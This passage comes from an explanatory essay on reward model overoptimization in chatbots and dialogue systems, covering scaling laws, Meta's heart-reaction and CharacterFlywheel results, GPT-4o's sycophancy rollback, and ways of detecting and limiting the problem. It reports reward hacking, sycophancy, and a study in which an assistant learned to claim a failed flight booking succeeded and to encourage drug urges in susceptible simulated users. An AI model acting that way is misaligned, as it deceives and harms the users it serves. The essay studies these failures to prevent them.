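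The best-of-n score is the same at two distances, one on each side of the peak, so a modest gain on a single test could mean that training stopped too soon or went on too long.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the ones the proxy had learned from.

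The gold model supplied the labels, so the experiment isolates the gap between prediction and ratings. It can't test whether ratings match what people want, which the researchers name as its main limitation. The gold model is also not a person, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found the same pattern with human judges, who at first preferred the summaries of more strongly optimized models and then liked them less. With enough optimization, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

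### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. The curve's errors were half those of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

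*Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a score against written grading criteria as the reward. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

A peak is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which an imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. It gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. A satisfaction formula that overrates every call by five points still ranks all policies correctly, so maximizing it does no harm.

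Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the 2022 results, which had no clear rule for the amount of preference data. They prove that in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support any more improvement, and further optimization mainly risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The rule is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a reward by collecting more labels. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40 percent.

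The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. But log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the peak score grows slowly with more data than that it follows the exact formula.

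Developers can also retrain the reward model during training. In the 2022 formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final score if α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two then raises the score as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly reports that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less each time.

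### Predicted heart reactions

All of these curves concern judges who compare answers for researchers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, instead used reactions from ordinary users of Meta's chatbot, who can attach a heart emoji to any answer. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. This is only a correlation, although they controlled for how much people had used the chatbot that first day.

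They trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters on a million answers to predict which ones would get a heart from users. Its average score across ten versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried those versions. None of the ten had been trained to get hearts, so this check, like Walker's cross-validation, shows only that the predictor works before a chatbot is trained to maximize its score.

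Next they trained three models that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were the same in all three. Each model answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Model | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
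| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain of 28 percent means roughly 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The published 95 percent interval implies a gain of 19 to 37 percent, though the calculation treats prompts as independent when one user can send many. Random assignment and the large number of prompts make this result much firmer than any from the early dialogue systems. For hearts, it is evidence against reward hacking, because training on predicted hearts produced more real hearts, and a higher weight produced more of them.

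Han and colleagues report that the live results moved in the predicted direction, but they do not compare the predicted and actual rise in hearts on a common scale, so it is less clear whether the prediction kept tracking the hearts. Hearts made up 10 percent of the classifier's training data but only 0.1 percent of real traffic. Without a correction, this difference inflates the predicted odds of a heart by a factor of about 110, which would distort such a comparison.

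The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye for no reason, turn after turn, when a user typed something unclear. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, where an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average answer to get a heart. People often give a heart as they leave, so the natural end of a conversation produces both the goodbye and the heart. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation doesn't make a heart more likely. The same confounding could make short calls look satisfying, and it persisted here despite 8 billion parameters and a million examples.

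The goodbyes can't explain much of the gain, however. They appeared in about 2 percent more of the answers than before, so even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, they would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Other closing phrases may have contributed. The researchers think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

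The researchers call the goodbyes reward hacking. That label may well fit if the goal is to help the user, but not if the goal is to get hearts, since hearts went up. If it does fit, part of the problem is that hearts are a flawed measure of helpfulness. The lower helpfulness score suggests that the label fits, but that score is also a prediction, from another reward model.

### A chatbot version that scored too well

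The clearest case of a predictor failing with real users is another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model that predicts which of two replies a trained annotator would find more engaging. For the eight versions after the public launch, Meta measured actual engagement in week-long randomized tests. "Breadth" was how regularly people used the product, and "depth" was how much they used it, counting only those who used it at all.

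Seven of the eight versions raised engagement; the exception was version 12. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with usually 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. In the live test, breadth rose by 0.05 percent and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 had the highest predicted score but the worst reception from users. If depth was the goal, this is reward hacking in the strict sense.

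The reward model predicts annotators' choices, while the live test measures use. The reward model may have mispredicted those choices, or annotators may have preferred version 12 while users lost interest. A second measure, based on conversations inside the company, makes a prediction error more likely, because version 12 won only 43.7 percent of the time by that measure. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a range where the reward model was unreliable. Engagement is also different from satisfaction, since people can spend a long time with something they later regret.

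The same project shows how quickly such predictors lose accuracy. The team periodically collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model. The table gives the accuracy of three successive reward models on pairs that annotators judged while chatting with the characters. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Reward model | Accuracy on its newest training batch | Accuracy on the following batch |
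|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 62.8% | 54.6% |

The predictor lost most of its predictive power on the next batch and regained it after retraining. The prompts and the questions annotators answered could change between batches along with the chatbot, so optimization is not the only possible cause. Even so, a developer who stopped collecting judgments would soon have had a predictor that did little better than chance on new conversations.

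Nie and colleagues also fitted predictors of user behavior, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation. The predictors agreed well with the main reward model in a small study, but the team decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so the predictor undervalued clarifying questions. They also tended to give it at the end, when the chatbot was being flattering. Some types of conversation received more approval than others, so the predictor could score well from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. It also relied too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation. All of these confounders could also have arisen in the telephone dialogues that Walker's group studied.

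A strange change in behavior after training isn't enough to show that the reward model caused it. The team once removed all emojis from the reward model's input, and the chatbot still went from 0.2 emojis per reply to 0.48 in 120 training steps, apparently because it was copying the style of earlier turns.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

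The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

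People often cite this episode as an example of Goodhart's law, and it is one, because users' ratings departed from their interests. It isn't evidence that a predictor departed from those ratings, since according to OpenAI's account, the reward favored what users approved of, and users approved of the result. Surveying users again after training, which is the best advice for satisfaction models, would therefore have produced reassuring answers. The account gives no figures, and the update included several changes at once, so how much the thumbs data contributed is OpenAI's own estimate.

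In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users who liked an answer at first might have rated it lower a week later. PARADISE surveys have the same weakness, because callers fill them in straight after the call.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between users' ratings and their interests in isolation. They trained a small, safety-trained language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used the ratings directly as the reward, so there was no fitted predictor that could fail.

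In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the error got poor ratings, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as the urge to use drugs, and it learned to encourage those who would rate encouragement highly. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to such influence, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave everyone else proper advice.

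No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough to produce the same behavior, which the 2 percent result supports. The booking scenario closely resembles ELVIS, whose formula relied on callers' own reports of completing the task. A caller who has just heard a confident wrong answer will report success and be satisfied, and the formula will predict that satisfaction correctly.

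### Satisfaction predictors in product decisions

The closest modern relative of PARADISE is probably *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Alibaba's Qwen unit uses to estimate satisfaction with whole conversations. The method runs each conversation through a language model with a favorable and an unfavorable assessment attached, and subtracts one set of internal activations from the other. A linear regression with five components, fitted to 700 expert-rated conversations, converts the difference into a score from 1 to 5.

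BoRP's predictions correlate at 0.81 with the experts' ratings (an R² of about 0.66), well above the figures for ELVIS or TOOT. But part of the better fit comes from the experts' ratings being easier to predict, since the experts followed a shared scoring guide and agreed closely, whereas callers gave different ratings to practically the same call. The correlation also doesn't show how well BoRP predicts what users themselves would report.

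The company uses the scores to monitor traffic and compare versions of its product in live tests. Sun and colleagues warn that BoRP is not a direct replacement for the reward models used in training, because it scores a whole session instead of each step. This makes BoRP harder to use in training, but it is a weak safeguard because Walker had already found a way to pass a whole-dialogue score back to earlier choices. Comparing versions is also a mild form of optimization. A company that keeps releasing whichever version has the higher predicted satisfaction is doing best-of-n sampling by hand, with a small n but a new round at every release.

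Asking a general-purpose language model to guess what users think is not yet a good alternative. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared such guesses with real users' satisfaction with a personalized research tool and found them unreliable. Neither providing three or six worked examples nor simplifying the question helped. The paper recommends training predictors on real users' ratings, as PARADISE did.

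### From billions of parameters to four weights

The numerical results don't apply to a regression with four predictors. The values of α and β are specific to particular neural networks, and so is the minimum of 2,000 comparisons, since a few hundred dialogues are enough to estimate four weights tolerably well. The rule that Aouad and colleagues derived assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. A regression assumes that the same weights apply to every call, so it learns much faster from data, but it makes the same mistake everywhere if the assumption is wrong.

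Among the neural networks, smaller proxies were easier to overoptimize, so a formula with only four weights may also be easy to overoptimize. But a policy can raise the formula's score only by changing four known measures, and a person can read the weights and work out in advance how a system might exploit the formula, whereas Han and colleagues had to read conversations to find the goodbyes.

The search was also weaker in the early systems, though not in the way one might expect. About 64 percent of ELVIS's training calls used system-initiative, judging by the average ratings. Suppose it chose equally often among its three ways of summarizing and three ways of reading messages. The combination that Walker tested would then have occurred in about 7 percent of the training calls, and always using it gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.07), or about 2.6. That is as far as best-of-37 sampling moves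 a language model, which is not a small distance. (Gao and colleagues caution against comparing different methods this way, and the example shows why.)

Best-of-37 sampling scores 37 finished answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it favors any answer that the proxy happens to overrate. ELVIS, by contrast, chose a strategy before the outcome of the call was known. Errors about individual calls averaged out, and only an error that affected a whole strategy could lead to a bad choice.

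The same confounding applies fully to predictors of user approval for language models, whatever the predictor's size. A good fit on conversations from before the language model was trained on this reward still doesn't show that the predictor will track approval afterward.

The early formulas were therefore safer than modern reward models mostly because the systems that maximized them could do so little. If a developer used the ELVIS formula today to train a language model that writes its own sentences, that limit would be gone. The formula would still have the same four weights, and the model could still raise its score by padding calls with easy questions.

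## How to detect and limit the failure

A developer would discover such padding by surveying callers again after training and comparing the reported gain in satisfaction with the predicted one. This check works for all four kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. It can't reveal answers that please people without helping them, and it only works once some people have used the new policy. Other safeguards act earlier, but none replaces this check.

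### How many calls to survey

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points between two policies at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

n = 16 · s² / d²

independent dialogues per policy, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. For 2 points on the 40-point survey, with an assumed s of 6, that is 16 × 36 / 4 = 144. Detecting a single point would take 576.

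Studies often have each person make several calls, and one person's ratings are not independent. If each person makes three calls and the ratings of any two correlate at 0.5, the number of dialogues has to double (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2), to 288. The test of the trained ELVIS had 18 dialogues. Having the same people try both policies, as Rieser and Lemon did, needs far fewer dialogues, because a generous rater then raises both averages equally.

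| Design | Dialogues per policy | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| One call per person | 144 | 288 |
| Three calls per person | 288 | 192 |
| Three calls per person with each policy | 72 | 24 |

The last row is a minimum because it assumes that people differ only in how generously they rate, not in which policy they prefer. Callers improve with practice, so half of them should start with one policy and half with the other.

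These figures are for detecting a gain in satisfaction. To test the formula, a developer can subtract the predicted total from the reported one for every call and compare the average differences under the two policies. This measures the gap between the actual and the predicted gain, and it needs fewer calls because the prediction removes some of the variation. With an R² of 0.39, the remaining variance is 0.61 × 36 = 22, and 88 independent dialogues per policy are enough to detect a gap of 2 points. The old policy should run during the same weeks as the new one, because a change in who is calling could otherwise look like an error in the formula.

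### What refitting adds

Once the new ratings exist, refitting the formula takes little work and can show where it went wrong, which a comparison of averages can't. A simple method is to combine the calls from both policies and add to the regression a term for the policy and a term for the policy multiplied by each predictor. The multiplied terms measure changes in the weights, and the policy term measures a change in satisfaction that the predictors miss. If a new set of prompts sounds rude and lowers every rating by three points, all the weights may stay the same, so a developer who looks only at the weights would miss the drop.

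A shift in the weights is a fairly imprecise warning. With 144 independent dialogues per policy and an R² of 0.39, a standardized weight has a standard error of about 0.07, so a shift of less than roughly 0.2 could easily be chance. A real shift can also be misleading. For example, task completion dropped out of the music player's formula only because nearly everyone completed the task. Replacing the old weights automatically would therefore be a mistake.

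Refitting the model on new calls helps most with the extremal failure, because those calls cover regions where the old recordings had no data. It helps much less with confounding, which usually affects the new calls too.

### Assigning strategies at random

A randomized experiment avoids confounding. Suppose a computer randomly chooses, at the start of each call, whether the system will confirm what it heard. The choice doesn't depend on how noisy the line is or how complicated the request is, so on average the calls with and without confirmation include the same share of difficult ones. The difference between the two groups' average ratings then estimates the whole effect of confirming, including any effect through longer calls, fewer mistakes or something that nobody logged. This estimate doesn't use the fitted model, so it is valid even if the model's predictors don't cause satisfaction.

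Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the conditions under which observed preferences have this causal meaning. The recorded preference must be the person's response to what they saw, nothing unmeasured may influence both what people see and how they judge it, and every option must have some chance of appearing. Ordinary feedback on language models often violates the second condition because people write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other people do. A reward model could learn to predict that jargon pleases everyone. Randomly assigning the prompts as well as the answers would prevent this.

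The method becomes impractical when there are many strategies. ELVIS had 18 combinations of initiative, summarizing and reading styles, so testing each on 144 calls would take 2,592 calls. If the effects of the three choices add up, every call provides evidence about all three, and 432 calls are enough. But ELVIS could also learn to change its summarizing and reading styles as the task progressed. Walker counted 1,062,882 policies, but only 1,458 of them differ in what a caller could experience, because a policy that opens with one initiative style never reaches the choices that follow the other. Testing each of those 144 times would take about 210,000 calls. For a language model that writes its own sentences, there is no list of strategies to test.

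A developer can use the formula to find a promising policy and then randomly assign callers to that policy or the old one. Meta tested chatbot versions this way. The final comparison needs new calls because chance tends to inflate the score of whichever strategy looked best in the earlier ones. If 18 equally good strategies each had 144 ratings, the best-looking one would still appear about 0.9 points better than average.

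A developer can also use random assignment to test a single weight, such as the one on recognition. Walker and colleagues had no better recognizer to install, but it is easier to make recognition worse. Engelbrecht and Möller's household experiment inserted errors into what the system received. A developer could do this at random for volunteers, then check whether satisfaction falls by as much as the formula predicts. The errors would annoy some volunteers, but the test would estimate the effect of recognition on satisfaction, not just the correlation between them.

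### Staying near the rated calls

The simplest way to keep a policy near the recorded calls is to restrict its actions to ones that callers have already experienced, as ELVIS did. When there are too many possible actions for that, developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give the standard version for language models, in which training maximizes

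average reward − β · KL

where KL is the divergence from the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this gives each action y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is its original probability and r(y) its reward.

Suppose the old system ended 1 percent of calls early, and the formula wrongly scores ending early one point higher than carrying on. With β = 1, the odds of ending early rise by a factor of 2.7, and about 3 percent of calls end early. With β = 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and 60 percent of calls end early. An action the old system never took keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. The penalty therefore limits the extremal failure, but how well it does so depends on β, and the formula does not determine what β should be.

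A strong penalty also holds back real improvements. The music player's learned policy was better than the imitation policy largely because it stopped doing what the operators had done, and a penalty for leaving their habits would have kept some of the long lists. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" model in place of human judges. With a single reward model and a quarter of its training labels corrupted, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling late in training, and this noticeably reduced performance.

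### Cautious estimates where data are thin

A penalty of 0.01 was enough when Coste and colleagues also lowered the reward for answers on which their reward models disagreed. They trained several models on the same data and used either the lowest prediction or the average minus an amount that increased with disagreement. Models trained this way should give similar predictions for familiar answers and different predictions for unfamiliar ones, so a policy should gain little from moving to answers that only one model overrates.

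In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, combining models improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Averaging the predictions did not prevent overoptimization when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning with no distance penalty, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their average and about 20 percent when the reward penalized disagreement, which supports the explanation.

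Adding models stopped helping after about four or five. Training and running several models multiplies the computation required, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a way to get a cautious estimate without building a full set.

For a regression with four weights, caution takes little extra work, because a developer can use the lower end of the predicted rating's margin of error as the reward. In the invented train-timetable data, Agent C, which never repaired anything, had a predicted rating of 3.7, with a 95 percent interval starting at 2.9. Agent B's predicted rating was 3.6, but its calls were closer to the center of the data, so its interval started at about 3.2. A developer who used the lower ends would therefore have chosen Agent B, which was the right choice if callers hated Agent C, but would still have ranked Agent C well above Agent A,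 which is probably wrong.

This kind of caution protects against estimation error and, to some extent, extrapolation, but not against confounding. In the example of hurried calls, refitting the formula to different halves of the recordings would give a weight on length close to −1.7 each time, although the true effect was −0.2.

### Building the model on causes

Several groups have tried to remove confounding from the reward model. Wang and colleagues choose a feature that should not matter, such as answer length, and penalize the reward model when the distribution of its scores varies with that feature. To test this, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the training data, placing it in the preferred answer 80 percent of the time and in the rejected one otherwise. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 93 percent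 of test prompts. The new method reduced this to 63 percent, and a variant that applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 20 percent.

That variant was less successful on film reviews. It reduced the bias but lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned the planted topics from about 74 to 58 percent, while the plainer version raised it to 88 percent. A more basic limitation is that the developer must know and measure the feature in advance. The developer of a telephone system can't apply the method to the caller's difficulty if the logs don't record it. Applying it to call length instead would remove the real effect of length along with the confounded part.

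In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list features that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, and to treat two answers as tied when they are paired with an unrelated question, since neither then has any merit. On a standard benchmark, this raised accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over the strongest rival method. But when the researchers reworded the benchmark's inputs without changing their meaning, accuracy still fell by about 20 percent, compared with 22 percent for the rival. They also tested the method only by choosing the best of up to 32 answers, a much weaker test than reinforcement learning.

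A third method, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require anyone to name the relevant or irrelevant features. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those estimates inaccurate. When the researchers added a stock opening phrase to the data, their model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model.

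The paper that introduces CausalRM also compares predicted reward with the share of correct answers throughout training on mathematics problems. A satisfaction model needs this kind of check. GoalRM and InfoRM in the table are earlier methods that, like CausalRM, filter out irrelevant features.

| Reward model | Accuracy at predicting preferences | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 66.9% |
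| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM predicted preferences almost as well as the standard model, but training on it made the language model much worse than it was before, and InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the true score. This could hardly have been foreseen from accuracy on held-out data. A method designed to prevent reward hacking can therefore cause it, so developers who use such a method still have to check the results.

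CausalRM ignores the planted phrase, but it is unclear why. The phrase predicts preferences, so the second predictor should push it out of the unused part of the representation and into the part that sets the reward. The results are good, but they don't show that the method has found causes. Satisfaction models deal with conversations of several turns, where confounders can change along the way, but Yang and colleagues leave these to future work. Users did not rate the trained models in any of the three projects, which relied on automatic measures and judgments by other language models.

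Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why a better model is only a partial remedy. They created preferences from two qualities of an answer, truthfulness and following instructions, and varied how strongly the two correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent on similar data, but from 64.5 to 57.8 percent on data where the correlation was negative. In another experiment, they tried to predict how people who wanted helpful answers would judge prompts written by people testing for harm, and vice versa. When the training data contained no such combinations, every model they tried scored below 55 percent, including one with a causal design. Adding some of the missing combinations improved every model. They conclude that developers should deliberately vary features when they collect data, which for a dialogue system means going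 back to random assignment.

### The cost of asking

Collecting ratings is expensive, and the formula was meant to avoid it. Walker also hoped that automatic measures would let a system calculate its reward during a live call, which it can't do if it has to wait for a survey.

But checking a formula takes far fewer ratings than rating every call, and the number needed doesn't grow with the number of calls. A service that handles 10,000 calls a month could compare two policies with 288 ratings from different callers, about 3 percent of a month's calls. If only one caller in ten answers a survey, the service has to ask 2,880 people, and those who answer may not be typical. The objection is stronger in a laboratory. ELVIS's training data came from 219 dialogues, so a check with 144 new dialogues per policy, or 288 in total, would have needed more dialogues than the training data did. Even the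 smallest design in the table above needs 144 in total.

Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, trained a restaurant guide with fewer user ratings. The system predicted whether each call had succeeded and asked the caller only when the prediction was uncertain. It asked in 454 of the 2,550 training calls, or 18 percent. Late in training, callers reported success in 90.9 percent of calls, compared with 87.1 percent for a system that asked after every call and treated every answer as correct. The selective system probably did better because it allowed for mistaken answers, which were common among the paid callers. Callers reported whether they had found all the information they wanted, so the result concerns success more than satisfaction.

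This approach is weak on the calls where the system didn't ask the caller for a rating. Callers considered 204 of those calls failures, but the predictor identified only 52 percent of them and rewarded the other 98 or so as successes. Su and colleagues know about these errors only because the paid callers rated every call for the experiment. A live system that asks only when it is uncertain would never find the calls it is confidently wrong about, so it should also survey some callers at random.
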